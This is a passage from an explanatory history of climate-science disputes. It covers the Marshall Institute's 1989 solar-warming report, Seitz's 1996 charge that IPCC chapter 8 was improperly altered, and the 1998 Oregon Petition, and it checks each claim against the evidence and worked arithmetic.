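John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, wrote to Nierenberg in November 1983 that everyone liked the report, and joked that the lack of interesting hate mail was "no fun at all". When Oreskes sent Perry a draft of the 2008 article, he replied that she was judging a 1983 report by what people believed in 2007. He wrote that he would not have let the report go forward over a member's explicit objection, and that people of that calibre were "not easily cowed". Perry was on the staff and was recalling events from 24 years earlier, but his 1983 note shows that he had not changed his story.

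Nierenberg wrote in the preface that all members endorsed the synthesis "wholeheartedly and responsibly" and that no major dissent emerged, and nobody has produced an objection from any member. Still, members could have endorsed a synthesis that they would have written differently. Jesse Ausubel, a staff member, wrote most of it, and Nierenberg edited it. Nierenberg took more trouble over the executive summary. He worried over every word and was proud when the *New York Times* printed it in full, according to a passage from the academy's memoir of him reproduced in The Parrot and the Igloo. Far more people read those few pages than the chapters, so his choice of emphasis mattered more than anyone else's. Oreskes and her co-authors have a fair point about that emphasis, particularly in the synthesis's cheerful last paragraph, but they have not shown that he overrode his colleagues.

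His opinions may also have changed. The memoir describes him as fighting what he saw as exaggerated concern about carbon dioxide for the rest of his life, but his work with the institute from 1989 can't show what he was trying to do in 1983. His son's group found the reviews and some drafts, but not the one the reviewers read or the committee's formal response. The text changed substantially before publication, and without those two documents nobody can tell which changes the reviewers prompted and which the chairman made on his own.

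## Did the 1989 report show that the sun was to blame for warming?

In late 1989 the institute released *Scientific Perspectives on the Greenhouse Problem*, a short, unrefereed report in which the founders argued that the sun had caused most of the past century's warming. The published version credits all three founders, but some encyclopedias credit only Nierenberg, perhaps because he had chaired the academy's 1983 study of carbon dioxide.

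The Canadian government adviser Hengeveld pointed out in *Controversy About Global Warming* (1990) that the institute's physicists did not dismiss the greenhouse theory. They accepted that the earth had warmed by about 0.5°C in a hundred years, but doubted that carbon dioxide was the main cause. They also thought the uncertainties were so large that the warming forecast for the next century might never happen.

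### Warming before 1940

The founders' main argument was about timing. In *What Happened to the Greenhouse Effect?*, Jastrow (1992) recalled that they had noticed nearly all the warming came before 1940, while two-thirds of the greenhouse gases entered the air afterwards. "Greenhouse gases cannot produce a warming that occurred before they existed," he wrote. Temperatures also fell slightly from 1940 until about 1970, even though carbon dioxide kept rising.

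The sun seemed to fit the temperature record better. Sunspots are dark patches that multiply when the sun is magnetically active, in a cycle of about 11 years. The founders smoothed out this cycle by averaging the counts over 33 years, and got a curve that peaked around 1945 and fell until about 1970, much as the temperature did. They also attributed "little ice ages" in the fifteenth, seventeenth and nineteenth centuries to a weak sun. On this view, the recent warming was a return to normal, and another cold spell might arrive in the twenty-first century. If the sun had caused most of the warming, carbon dioxide had to be a weak influence, and the founders expected it to add only about 1°C in the next century, according to Fernau's *Letter to the Editor*. They advised the government to spend $100 million on supercomputers and wait three to five years for better forecasts.

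The timing is a good argument against the view that carbon dioxide alone controls the temperature. It doesn't rule out some greenhouse warming before 1940, because on Jastrow's own figures a third of the gases were in the air by then. The claim also weakened over time, from nearly all of the twentieth century's warming occurring before 1940 to "at least half" in the preface to a later lecture by the astronomer Sallie Baliunas, in *Hot Times Or Hot Air*.

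### Comparing sunlight with carbon dioxide

Climate scientists compare causes of warming by their radiative forcing, the change each one makes to the planet's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. James Hansen of the Goddard Institute for Space Studies, whom Jastrow had started on the greenhouse problem, used this method to answer the report at a NASA conference in April 1990. *Comparison of Solar and Other Influences on Long-Term Climate* (Hansen, Lacis and Ruedy, 1990) used satellite measurements of the sun's output, which had fallen by about 0.1 per cent in the early 1980s.

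Sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square metre that faces it directly above the atmosphere. The earth's surface has four times the area of its disc, and the planet reflects about 30 per cent of the light, so a change of 0.1 per cent gives a forcing of

1,361 × 0.001 × 0.7 ÷ 4 = 0.24 watts per square metre

Carbon dioxide had risen from about 280 parts per million before industry to 353 in 1990. A standard approximation gives

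5.35 × ln(353 ÷ 280) = 1.24 watts per square metre

Carbon dioxide alone had therefore changed the energy balance about five times as much as the measured variation in the sun. Methane and the other greenhouse gases brought the total to between 2 and 2.5 watts.

If a brightening of 0.1 per cent had nevertheless caused the whole 0.5°C of warming, each watt would have produced about 2.1°C. Doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.7 watts, so it should warm the planet by nearly 8°C. The founders expected about 1°C, which is only 0.27°C per watt. To keep both figures, they needed a mechanism that made the climate respond almost eight times as strongly to a watt of sunlight as to a watt of greenhouse forcing. The climate modeller Stephen Schneider made the same objection without the arithmetic, according to *Climate Science 2* (2013), a blog's abridgement of *Merchants of Doubt*. Hansen's group had tested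 the point by running their model with a 2 per cent change in sunlight and then with doubled carbon dioxide, and the two runs gave broadly similar changes in climate.

Jastrow conceded that a 0.1 per cent variation in the sun was too little to explain the warming. He relied instead on Baliunas, who had compared the sun with similar stars and estimated that it had varied by about half a per cent over the century. He and Eric Posmentier, a colleague at Dartmouth, put her figures into a climate model and found that it reproduced the temperature record.

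A change of half a per cent amounts to about 1.2 watts, so the sun would no longer need special amplification. But if 1.2 watts of sunlight produced 0.5°C, then at least 2 watts of greenhouse forcing should have added another 0.8°C, and the earth had warmed by only 0.5°C in all. Something must have been cooling it. The obvious candidate was aerosols, the fine particles in industrial haze, which reflect sunlight. Hansen and his co-authors put their direct effect at between −0.5 and −1 watt, with a further and very uncertain effect through clouds. Aerosols could have reconciled the solar theory with the observed warming, but only if pollution was masking a good deal of greenhouse warming.

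The evidence from the stars held up for only about a decade. Astronomers then found that the stars with large variations were not so much like the sun after all, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Changing Sun, Changing Climate?* (2026).

Hansen accepted that the sun could affect the climate. Measurements from the ground were consistent with changes in its brightness of up to 0.3 per cent over two centuries, and he calculated that a decline of that size, if it lasted a hundred years, could have caused the Little Ice Age. He objected to the suggestion that a dimming sun might cancel the greenhouse effect. He calculated that the sun would have to dim by 2 per cent to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide; the formulas above give about 1.6 per cent. Hansen and Lacis (1990) reached the same conclusion in *Sun and dust versus greenhouse gases*, published in *Nature*. In *Climate forcings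 in the Industrial era*, Hansen, Sato and colleagues (1998) acknowledged that the sun might matter more than a comparison with greenhouse gases alone suggests, because aerosols cancel part of the greenhouse forcing.

### The sunspot curve and the missing panels

Mark Fernau, a scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, tried to reproduce the sunspot curve and couldn't. The sunspot peaks of the late 1940s and late 1950s were much higher than any in the previous sixty years, so the curve's decline in the 1950s looked odd to him. The founders had not explained their method, so he tried two kinds of average. When he averaged each year with the 32 before it, the curve peaked around 1970. When he centred the average on each year, the curve had a small peak in the 1940s, then rose again and stayed high into the early 1970s. Either way, solar activity was increasing during much of the period when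 the earth was cooling. If Fernau was right, the sunspot curve did not match the temperature record, and the founders' main conclusion depended on that match.

The founders' forecast of a weaker sun also contained a mistake. Cosmic rays produce carbon-14 in the atmosphere, and an active sun deflects some of them, so tree rings from active periods contain less of it. The rings lag behind the sun because carbon takes time to circulate. Minze Stuiver, a leading expert on this record, wrote to *Science* that the founders had applied a 50-year correction for the lag to figures that did not need it. With the error removed, he "hesitantly" expected the sun to become more active in the next century. He also called the link between solar activity and climate "tenuous at best". In January 1990, *Science* published Nierenberg's defence of the report alongside letters from Jastrow and from Richard Lindzen,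 an MIT meteorologist who had endorsed it. Fernau, who had followed the exchange, still had to guess how the founders had calculated the curve.

Oreskes and Conway make a more serious charge, that the founders used a graph selectively. *Climate Impact of Increasing Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* (Hansen, Johnson and colleagues, 1981), the source of the graph, presented the past century's temperatures as calculated with carbon dioxide alone, then with volcanoes added, and then with the sun as well. The founders reproduced only the first curve, which fits the observations worst. Carbon dioxide and volcanoes together accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in the smoothed temperature record.

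The pseudonymous blogger Rabett (2008), in *No No Nierenberg or the wabid wabbit attacks*, printed the founders' caption, in which they state that the dashed line shows the effect of carbon dioxide. Nicolas Nierenberg relied on this when he defended his father in the comments. He said the observed temperatures did depart from that line, though he did not think this proved anything either way. He also recalled that the founders then mentioned aerosols and other explanations for the mismatch, and said these felt ad hoc.

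The caption was accurate, but the graph was still misleading. It showed a greenhouse calculation that didn't match the temperature record, and left out the much better match that the same scientists had obtained in the same figure. There was independent evidence for including volcanoes, since astronomers had measured how their dust dimmed the sky. The omission was odd as well as unfair, because the panel that included the sun was some of the best published evidence that the sun had played a part. That panel supported a modest solar role, but not the claim that the sun had caused most of the warming.

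Rabett also complains that the plotted temperatures stop around 1983, although Hansen had published figures up to 1987. The omission matters a little, because the missing years were warm and the founders' argument depended on there having been little warming since 1940. One of the blog's readers, however, thought it trivial.

### What the IPCC said in 1990

The committee that coordinated world climate research dismissed the report as poor science, and some American researchers called it "noisy, junk science". Jastrow told reporters that "an anti-growth, anti-business ideology" motivated people who insisted on steady warming. Hengeveld also recorded calmer answers from some scientists, who said that the founders were right about the uncertainty, but that it was nothing new and the problem might turn out to be bigger than expected as well as smaller.

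The IPCC's first report, in 1990, was a far larger undertaking. The environmental writer Donella Meadows counted 170 scientists from 25 countries at its workshops, 34 authors and another 200 reviewers. They expected continued emissions to warm the planet by about 0.3°C a decade. But they did not claim that greenhouse gases had caused the warming so far, which they said was about the same size as natural variations. In 1988 Hansen had told Congress that he could ascribe the warming to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence". The founders had good reason to say he had gone further than the evidence then allowed, though he turned out to be right about the cause.

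The founders advised waiting, but their own estimates were less cautious. For a second report, in 1991, they assumed that greenhouse gases had caused all 0.5°C of the warming, and calculated that a further doubling would add 1.1°C. They called this an upper limit, but it would be one only if the climate had finished responding and nothing had masked the warming, and neither was true. The oceans delay the response by decades, as Charney's group had warned in 1979. If aerosols had cancelled half of the 2 watts of greenhouse forcing, the same 0.5°C would imply twice as much warming to come.

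In 1992 they cut the estimate to 0.5°C because thirteen years of satellite data showed only a fifth of the warming that models predicted. Hansen had already explained why such a short record couldn't support that conclusion. Even the optimistic estimate of the satellites' error, 0.005°C a year, adds up to 0.5°C over a century, as much as all the warming since the 1880s.

### The White House

During the 1988 campaign, George H. W. Bush had promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* reports that in January 1989 his secretary of state, James Baker, told an IPCC meeting that the world could not wait for scientists to clear up every uncertainty. John Sununu, the chief of staff and an engineer by training, was more sceptical than Baker and had more influence over domestic policy.

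Nierenberg presented the report to White House staff, including members of the Council of Economic Advisers and the Office of Management and Budget. Oreskes and Conway say the briefing stopped the momentum towards action. In February 1991 Jastrow wrote to a vice president of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, that scientists generally held the report responsible for the administration's opposition to carbon taxes and limits on fossil fuels.

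Jastrow had an obvious reason to tell an oil lobbyist how effective the institute had been. Others had given the administration similar advice. In late September 1989, Lindzen and Jerome Namias, a meteorologist at Scripps, had written to Bush that the forecasts were useless to policymakers, according to a news article reprinted by MasterResource, a free-market energy blog. In November the United States resisted emissions targets at a ministerial meeting in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, and some observers blamed the institute. But the report more probably gave Sununu and his allies a scientific argument for a position they already held. The argument was still useful to them because it came from a former president of the National Academy of Sciences and two former directors of major laboratories.

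They did not win completely. Bush also had advice from his science adviser, the Yale physicist Allan Bromley, and in June 1992 he signed the United Nations climate convention, although some in his administration opposed it. But the treaty set no binding limits on emissions, so he could sign it without accepting the carbon taxes that the institute opposed.

### The forecasts against the record

In NASA's surface record, 2015 to 2024 was about 0.7°C warmer than the 1980s, or about 0.2°C a decade. The IPCC's forecast of 0.3°C a decade was too high. The institute's founders gave 1.1°C as an upper limit, which would look quite good as a forecast for 2050, but they then halved it. Warming passed their final estimate of 0.5°C, which they had expected to take most of a century, during the 2010s.

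The sun cannot explain this warming. The American Institute of Physics reports that solar activity has not risen since 1950, and average sunspot numbers have fallen since 1980. A brighter sun would also have warmed the stratosphere, which has cooled. The IPCC's latest full assessment, in 2021, estimated the forcing since 1750 at 0.01 watts per square metre from the sun, with an upper bound of 0.08, and 2.16 from carbon dioxide.

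The founders' argument was stronger for the years before 1940, when solar activity was rising. By 2000 most experts thought it likely that the sun had contributed to that early warming. The founders also came closer than Stuiver to predicting what the sun would do next. The solar cycle that ended in 2019 was the weakest in about a century, but the planet kept warming throughout it.

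## Was the IPCC's 1995 report altered improperly, as Seitz charged?

In its second report, finished at the end of 1995, the IPCC went further than it had in 1990 and concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". The evidence was in chapter 8. In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, writing as chairman of the institute, claimed that someone had rewritten that chapter after the scientists had accepted it, and that the changes deceived the public.

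### Matching the pattern of warming to its cause

The chapter extracts in *IPCC 1995 Scientific Assessment Highlights* (1997) distinguish detecting a change in climate from attributing it to people. Detection means showing that the change is highly unusual statistically, without giving a reason for it. Attributing the change to people requires showing that their emissions are needed to explain it.

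The planet's average temperature is a poor guide to either, because a natural fluctuation could in principle have produced the half-degree rise of the past century. Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, compared judging the odds of such a fluctuation from one century of thermometer readings to judging a coin from a single toss. Tree rings, glaciers and ice cores suggested that a natural swing of this size might occur about once in a thousand years.

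Fingerprinting identifies the cause of warming from where it occurs. A brighter sun would warm both the stratosphere and the lower atmosphere, whereas greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere. Sulphate haze from burning coal and oil cools mainly the Northern Hemisphere, by day and especially in summer. Models that included only carbon dioxide had predicted twice the observed warming, with more in the north than in the south. Sceptics correctly pointed out that this did not fit the record. Adding sulphates improved the fit, which became closer over the decades, as it should if the human effect was growing.

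One common measure of fit is the pattern correlation,

r = Σ(oᵢ − ō)(mᵢ − m̄) ÷ √[Σ(oᵢ − ō)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

where oᵢ is the observed change at one place or height, mᵢ is the change there in the model, and ō and m̄ are the averages. Subtracting the averages removes the overall warming and leaves only the pattern. If every change in the model were twice as large, r would stay the same. Scientists can therefore recognise a fingerprint without knowing how big the human effect is. To decide whether the match could be luck, however, they have to know how much the climate varies by itself over a century, and in 1995 they depended heavily on models for that. Schneider, a climate modeller, put the chance that the pattern was a random event at roughly 10 per cent.

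### From the October draft to the printed chapter

Santer's *Close Encounters of the Absurd Kind* (2010) describes how at least two scientists turned down the job of leading Chapter 8 before Benjamin Santer of Livermore accepted it. His team was not complete until April 1994, months after the other chapter teams had begun work. In July 1995 he presented the new fingerprint studies to about 70 scientists in Asheville, North Carolina. The IPCC sent governments and lobby groups a draft dated 9 October.

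Delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid from 27 to 29 November to agree on a short summary for policymakers and accept the eleven chapters it was based on. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted a very weak statement on human influence or none, and the Kenyan delegate proposed dropping chapter 8. John Houghton, who co-chaired the meeting, set up a small group to work on the disputed passages. The Kenyan joined it, listened for several hours and told the plenary that he had no more objections, according to Schneider, who sat next to him. The Saudis and Kuwaitis stayed away from the group and kept objecting. On the last night the delegates argued over whether to call the human influence "measurable", "appreciable", "detectable" or "substantial", until Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, suggested "discernible".

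Santer revised the chapter in early December, and the full IPCC accepted the whole report in Rome later that month. The printed chapter became available on 14 May 1996. The Global Climate Coalition, a group of US businesses that opposed immediate cuts in emissions, compared it with the October draft and sent the press a nine-page complaint about "scientific cleansing". The trade paper *Energy Daily* reported the complaint on 22 May and the *Washington Times* two days later. Seitz's article appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* on 12 June, a few weeks before governments met in Geneva to discuss limits on emissions.

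### The charge

In *A Major Deception on Global Warming*, Seitz (1996) noted that he had been president of both the NAS and the APS, and wrote that in more than sixty years in science he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". He charged that someone had changed or deleted more than 15 sections of chapter 8 after the scientists had accepted the text, and that nearly all the changes removed hints of scepticism. He said IPCC rules did not permit this. He concluded that if the IPCC could not follow its own procedures, governments should abandon at least its scientific work and find more reliable advice.

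Seitz admitted that he was "in no position to know" who had made the changes, but he said Santer must presumably take most of the responsibility. Seitz had not been in Madrid, and although he could have asked the chapter's lead authors or the IPCC's officers, he contacted none of them before publishing. Santer never hid that he had made the changes.

### What the rules allowed

Governments approve an IPCC summary line by line, but they only accept the chapters, trusting the authors to have dealt properly with reviewers' comments. Edwards and Schneider found no rule in the 1993 procedures that set when an accepted chapter becomes final. The rules "neither allow nor prohibit" later changes. Seitz was therefore literally correct that no rule permitted the changes, though none forbade them. Santer and his colleagues overstated their case too when they replied that IPCC procedures had required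 the changes. Authors did have to respond to comments, and Santer received a stack of new ones when he arrived in Madrid, but no rule set a deadline for his response.

The written rules don't settle the question, so the best guide is what people at the meeting expected. Before the meeting, the US government asked the IPCC not to finalise the chapters until the Madrid discussions were over, and to have the authors modify their text afterwards. The Global Climate Coalition's *The IPCC* (1996), the complaint that started the affair, concedes that Houghton announced at the end of the session that the authors would bring the chapters into line with the summary. The coalition protested that this was after midnight, when most delegates had left and the rest were hurrying out before the building closed at one. That would explain why nobody objected on the spot, but not why none of the 96 countries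 complained in the months that followed, when Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had every reason to.

The critics had a better argument when they objected that the chapter had been changed to fit the summary, since a summary should follow the chapter it summarises. The physicist Fred Singer, who ran a small group opposed to the IPCC's conclusions, made this argument in the *Journal* in July, after *Nature* had quoted unnamed IPCC officials as saying that this was the purpose of the revision. *Hot Politics*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also cites the American request as a sign that governments were steering the scientists. Santer denies this and says that he revised the chapter only for scientific reasons. But at least one word, Bolin's "discernible", was a compromise for the summary that was then carried into the published chapter.

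Another part of the same report shows that authors could refuse to change their chapters. Economists in a different working group had put a far higher value on lives in rich countries than in poor ones, and delegates from developing countries demanded that they rewrite or remove the chapter. As Asayama, De Pryck and Hulme recount in *Controversies*, the economists would not change their figures, so governments disowned many of the chapter's conclusions in their summary instead. The IPCC evidently accepted a chapter and a summary that disagreed. Santer therefore did not have to make his chapter match the summary, and probably no one could have forced him to write something he did not believe.

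Edwards and Schneider think Santer followed the IPCC's normal practice, but they blame the IPCC for leaving its procedure open to attack. Nobody reviewed the final version of the chapter after Santer finished it. They compare his changes to the small corrections an author makes to the proofs of an article. The comparison is generous, since authors don't usually remove a concluding section at that stage. Schneider was also hardly neutral, because he had helped redraft the disputed passages in Madrid.

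### What the missing sentences said

Seitz quoted three passages that were in the draft but missing from the book. The coalition had quoted all three at greater length, and the comparison reflects badly on him.

| Passage as Seitz gave it | The October draft | The published chapter |
|---|---|---|
| "None of the studies cited above" had clearly tied the changes to greenhouse gases | The same sentence, about studies of carbon dioxide that left out sulphates | Removed, with no equivalent that the coalition could find |
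| No study had attributed any of the change to human causes | The same, after a clause saying that some studies "have claimed detection" of a significant change | Few would argue that "completely unambiguous attribution" had already occurred |
| Claims of "positive detection" would stay controversial until scientists knew more about natural variability | Claims of "positive detection and attribution" | Some scientists claimed confident detection; others thought the uncertainties ruled out any answer |

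The first sentence was about older studies, which newer ones had largely replaced. Seitz left out the half of the second sentence that went against him. The third is missing two words, and without them the authors seem to doubt that anyone could yet detect a change, when they were writing about the harder task of detecting it and proving its cause. The coalition had printed the full wording.

About a fifth of the revised chapter still dealt with uncertainty, particularly about natural variability, and the chapter stated that the pattern studies had not been able to measure the size of the human effect. Santer (1996) explained in an email to the other authors, *Revisions to Chapter 8*, that his had been the only chapter with a summary at each end. Reviewers had criticised this, so he cut the closing summary and moved about half of its contents into the section before it. He found it ironic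 that he had fought at three drafting meetings to keep the sections on uncertainty, which colleagues wanted to cut because they partly overlapped with other chapters.

*Energy Daily* made the contrast look greater than it was by comparing the draft's closing summary with the book's opening summary. As an example of the difference, it quoted the new chapter's statement that the results "point towards a human influence on global climate". According to Santer, the October draft had the same sentence, except for the word "global".

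Even so, the tone changed. In the draft, the best answer to when scientists would detect and unambiguously attribute a human effect was "We do not know"; in the book, the answer "must be subjective". The draft had stated that "few if any" scientists would claim unambiguous attribution; the book dropped "if any" and changed "unambiguous" to "completely unambiguous". Santer also added that an effect nobody could yet measure was not necessarily negligible, which is true because of the way pattern correlations work, but also made the chapter sound more confident. He defended the changes as clearer and closer to the range of scientific opinion, because the draft had conflated detection and attribution. *Nature*, which took the IPCC's side in an editorial, saw some evidence of a "subtle shift" towards arguments that fitted the report's conclusions. That seems a fair description of the wording,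 but the changes fell far short of the "deception" Seitz alleged, since a reader of either version would have learned that the evidence pointed to a human influence and that nobody had proved it.

### The replies, and what the newspaper cut

Santer and about forty other IPCC scientists answered in the *Journal* on 25 June. They pointed out that Seitz was not a climate scientist, had taken no part in the report and had not seen the hundreds of review comments the authors had received. Bolin and the working group's co-chairmen, Houghton and Luiz Gylvan Meira Filho, wrote separately that Seitz had mistaken a draft for the final version. The Madrid meeting had accepted the chapter on condition that the authors revise it.

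The paper printed Santer's letter with minor changes but without the names of his co-signers. It cut more than half of the chairmen's letter, and the leaders of the American Meteorological Society and UCAR (a consortium of universities that do atmospheric research) complained about this in *An open letter to Ben Santer* (1996). The cuts included the explanation of the IPCC's review process, which Seitz had attacked, and the conclusion about human influence with its caveat. Readers could not learn about the condition agreed in Madrid until the *Journal* ran a second set of letters on 23 July, nearly six weeks after Seitz's article. *Reply to the Seitz, Singer, and Elsaesser letters* (1996) reproduces that second set.

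The two bodies also objected that an opinion piece by one person can influence the public as much as a letter from forty specialists. They were right about that, and right that attacking Santer's honesty was unfair. They were less convincing when they argued that scientific disputes belong in peer-reviewed journals, because Seitz's accusation was about procedure and no journal's referees could have settled it. But Seitz was himself poorly placed to defend peer review. When a reporter asked whether the institute's own pamphlets on climate were peer-reviewed, he said they were not, because they represented opinion.

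Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist who studied the affair in 1999, traced the charge to the coalition's document. She criticised both camps. *Merchants of Doubt and Conspiracy* (2010), a blog post attacking Oreskes's account, reproduces a passage in which Lahsen wrote that accusations of conspiracy rarely match how the accused see themselves, and so drive the two sides further apart. People readily accept such charges from their own side, and hardly anyone checks them. Her warning applies most obviously to Seitz, but the open letter to Santer had also alleged a "concerted and systematic effort" to discredit climate science while naming only Seitz. The blog post adds that Lahsen thought it unclear whether the IPCC had followed its procedures, and that the changes had not altered the meaning much. The post is plainly partisan, but Edwards and Schneider read the rules similarly.

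Seitz's article did not stop the report from influencing policy. On 17 July, in Geneva, the American delegation dropped its opposition to binding targets and quoted the IPCC at length. But the New Statesman (2010) reported that Singer and Dennis Avery repeated the accusation in a later book, claiming that Santer had "single-handedly reversed" the science of the entire report.

### New rules

In 1999 the IPCC revised its procedures and gave each chapter Review Editors, senior scientists who oversee the last stages of review. Climate Audit's *IPCC Review Editors Comments Online* quotes their duties, which include ensuring that authors properly consider every substantive comment and that the text reflects genuine controversies. Since its 2007 assessment the IPCC has also published its drafts, with all the comments and the authors' responses. If it had done so in 1996, anyone could have looked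 up why a sentence was deleted.

In *Peer Review* (2022), written after he had served as an author of the IPCC's sixth assessment, Edwards calls Seitz's charges "demonstrably untrue" because the governments had agreed to the changes. They had agreed that there should be changes but had not seen the new text, so his more cautious judgment of 1997 was better. He also acknowledges the limits of the new review system. The physical science volume alone drew about 78,000 comments, and only one of the three Review Editors assigned to his chapter was exceptionally diligent.

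### The finding since 1995

Some critics challenged the science itself. Singer claimed that the chapter rested mainly on two papers by Santer's group, but it cited more than 130. Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the University of Virginia, argued that one of the two, published in *Nature* in the summer of 1996, used a convenient stretch of the temperature record and that the fingerprint disappeared in a longer one. Other scientists could test this objection, which made it more useful than Seitz's. Santer's group repeated the analysis with more years of data and reported in *Nature* that December that the match had become stronger.

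Later assessments went further than chapter 8. In 2001 the IPCC judged that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. In June 2005 the NAS, Seitz's old academy, and ten other academies said in a joint statement that most of the recent warming was likely due to human activities (quoted by RealClimate, 2005, a blog run by climate scientists). By 2021 the IPCC was calling the human influence on warming unequivocal.

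## What did the Oregon Petition's signatures show?

Early in 1998, scientists across the United States received a card inviting them to oppose the Kyoto Protocol, the greenhouse gas treaty agreed the previous December. Arthur Robinson, a chemist, organised the mailing from the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private body he had helped to found in Cave Junction. Frederick Seitz wrote the covering letter. *Jokers Add Fake Names To Warming Petition* (The Seattle Times, 1998) reports that Robinson had more than 15,000 signatures within about six weeks, and that critics of global warming cited them at congressional hearings and on the Senate floor.

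### What was in the envelope

The envelope held the petition card, Seitz's letter, an eight-page article on the science and a reprint of an opinion piece from the *Wall Street Journal*. *Global Warming Petition Project* (Jagt, 1998), a post to an online discussion group, reproduces the first three from the petition's website.

The petition urged the government to reject the Kyoto agreement and any similar proposal. It said there was no "convincing scientific evidence" that greenhouse gases were causing, or would cause in the foreseeable future, "catastrophic heating" of the atmosphere, and that more carbon dioxide would greatly benefit plants and animals. The word "catastrophic" made the petition easier to sign. In 1995 the IPCC had claimed a discernible human influence on climate, not a catastrophe, so a scientist could accept that finding and still sign the petition.

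In his covering letter, Seitz wrote that the treaty rested on "flawed ideas" and that the data did not show any harm from burning fossil fuels. He signed as past president of the NAS and president emeritus of Rockefeller University but, as in his 1987 statement to Congress, left out his chairmanship of the Marshall Institute. The organisers said they had given the project its own name and postal address to avoid "any implied endorsements of individuals, groups, or institutions". That aim is hard to reconcile with using a covering letter from a former president of the NAS.

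The petition was Robinson's, although the Marshall Institute lent its name to the enclosed article and its chairman, Seitz, lent his to the whole mailing. Some accounts give the institute a larger role. Green Left's *Corporate disinformation on global warming* attributed the petition to Seitz and his associates there, and DeSmog's *Oregon Petition* calls the institute a co-publisher. But the organisers said they included staff of the Oregon institute, and the petition card names neither body. The Marshall Institute's address does appear on the article, below the Oregon institute's.

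### The science in the article

Robinson wrote the article with his son Zachary and two astrophysicists, Willie Soon and Sallie Baliunas, whose estimates of the sun's variation Jastrow had used. Their best evidence came from satellites, which showed the lower atmosphere cooling by about 0.05°C a decade since 1979, and weather balloons showed much the same. This was a real problem for climate models, which predicted that the lower atmosphere would warm at least as fast as the surface. But in August 1998, Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel reported in *Nature* that the satellites had been slowly losing height, and that correcting for this turned the cooling into a warming of 0.07°C a decade.

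The article also gave a "mean global trend" of −0.07°C a decade, which combined records of 19 years with records of only ten. Averaging four of its figures reproduces the result:

(−0.05 + 0.10 − 0.35 + 0.03) ÷ 4 = −0.07

The first two numbers are the 19-year trends for the atmosphere and the surface, and the last two are the ten-year trends. The 19-year trends alone average +0.025, a slight warming. Nearly all the cooling comes from the ten-year atmospheric figure, and ten years is too short to learn much about the climate.

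The authors suggested that warming oceans might have released the extra carbon dioxide. Yet they also reported that people emitted 5.5 billion tonnes of carbon a year while the air gained only 3 billion. The oceans and the land must have been absorbing the other 2.5 billion, so they could not have been the source of the increase. Science News' *When Is a Consensus on Climate Not a Consensus?* reported that Robinson was still making this argument ten years later. The article's claims about plants were better supported. In the field experiments it cited, extra carbon dioxide raised wheat yields by 10 per cent on well-watered land and 23 per cent on dry land.

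### The academy disowns the mailing

The article's layout closely resembled that of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Robinson told *Science* that he had copied the format because scientists like to read it, not to fool anyone. Seitz later admitted that copying it was stupid. A busy recipient who saw the layout and Seitz's title could easily conclude that the academy was behind the petition, and some researchers asked the academy whether someone was trying to hoodwink them.

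The governing Council of the National Academy of Sciences replied on 20 April in its *Statement of the Council of the NAS Regarding Global Change Petition* (1998). It said that the petition had "nothing to do with" the academy and did not reflect the conclusions of the academy's expert reports, and that no peer-reviewed journal had published the article. One of the Council's 17 members could not take part, and another, Edward David, who had once run Exxon's research company, abstained.

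The academy normally speaks through committees that take months or years to report, but here its Council publicly contradicted a former president within weeks. The Council cited a 1991 study that found greenhouse warming posed enough of a threat "to merit prompt responses" despite the uncertainties, but it did not examine the article's claims one by one. Later critics have made the statement sound harsher than it was. DeSmog's *Infamous Oregon Global Warming Petition Alive and Well* (2007) quotes the academy as calling the project "a deliberate attempt to mislead scientists", but the Council's statement contains no such sentence.

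In *Climate Change Weekly Report*, a memo to President Clinton, Stern (1998) wrote that the White House science office "did good work behind the scenes" with the academy "to beat back the Seitz petition". He did not explain what the office had done, and a presidential aide has an incentive to claim credit. Still, the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby, had some grounds for suspicion when its *Climate Watch Brief* (1998) complained in May that activists had recruited the academy. Its charge that the activists were trying to block open discussion was much weaker, because the Council had corrected a misunderstanding about who was behind the mailing and nobody had to take the petition down.

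### Who signed

Anyone with at least a bachelor's degree in one of a broad range of sciences could sign the petition, including engineers and doctors. The signature card asked for a name, an address, a degree and a field, but not an employer. The organisers published the names without affiliations, so outsiders had no practical way to distinguish between people with the same name.

Pranksters soon got fake names onto the petition. The list briefly included Geri Halliwell of the Spice Girls, listed with a doctorate in microbiology, and Robinson admitted that he couldn't filter out every fake when thousands of cards were arriving. The organisers replied, in a text copied on a blog as *Explanation* (2007), that they had removed Halliwell but that Perry Mason, whom reporters had mocked as a television lawyer, was a real chemist with a PhD. A few fake names among 15,000 hardly affect the total,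 but they show that the organisers' checks were weak. The organisers never explained how they confirmed the other names.

Robinson relaunched the petition in 2007, and the total eventually reached 31,487, including 9,029 people with PhDs. When a reporter from Science News asked him in 2008 how many climatologists had signed, he said 40. He also counted 341 meteorologists and 114 atmospheric scientists. The three groups made up 1.6 per cent of the signers at the time, and nobody had checked whether they worked in the fields they had trained in. Robinson saw no need for specialists. Whittenberger's *Misleading by Petition* quotes an email in which he called climate science "a very simple discipline" with limited data that were easily understood. Scientists can certainly find mistakes outside their own fields, but the signers had received only one review of the evidence, written by the organisers.

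Snopes' *30000 scientists reject climate change* quotes a 2001 follow-up by *Scientific American*, which sampled 30 of the 1,400 signers who claimed a PhD in a climate-related science and was able to identify 26. One had died and five didn't answer. Of the remaining 20, eleven still agreed with the petition, six would no longer sign it, and three did not remember it. Only three of the eleven had relevant expertise, and only one of those was an active climate researcher.

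The magazine estimated from this that the petition had a core of about 200 climate researchers. It seems to have applied the proportion in its sample, three out of 20, to all 1,400, which gives 210. With so small a sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 530. Even about 45 would mean that some qualified people agreed with Robinson.

### 31,000 out of how many?

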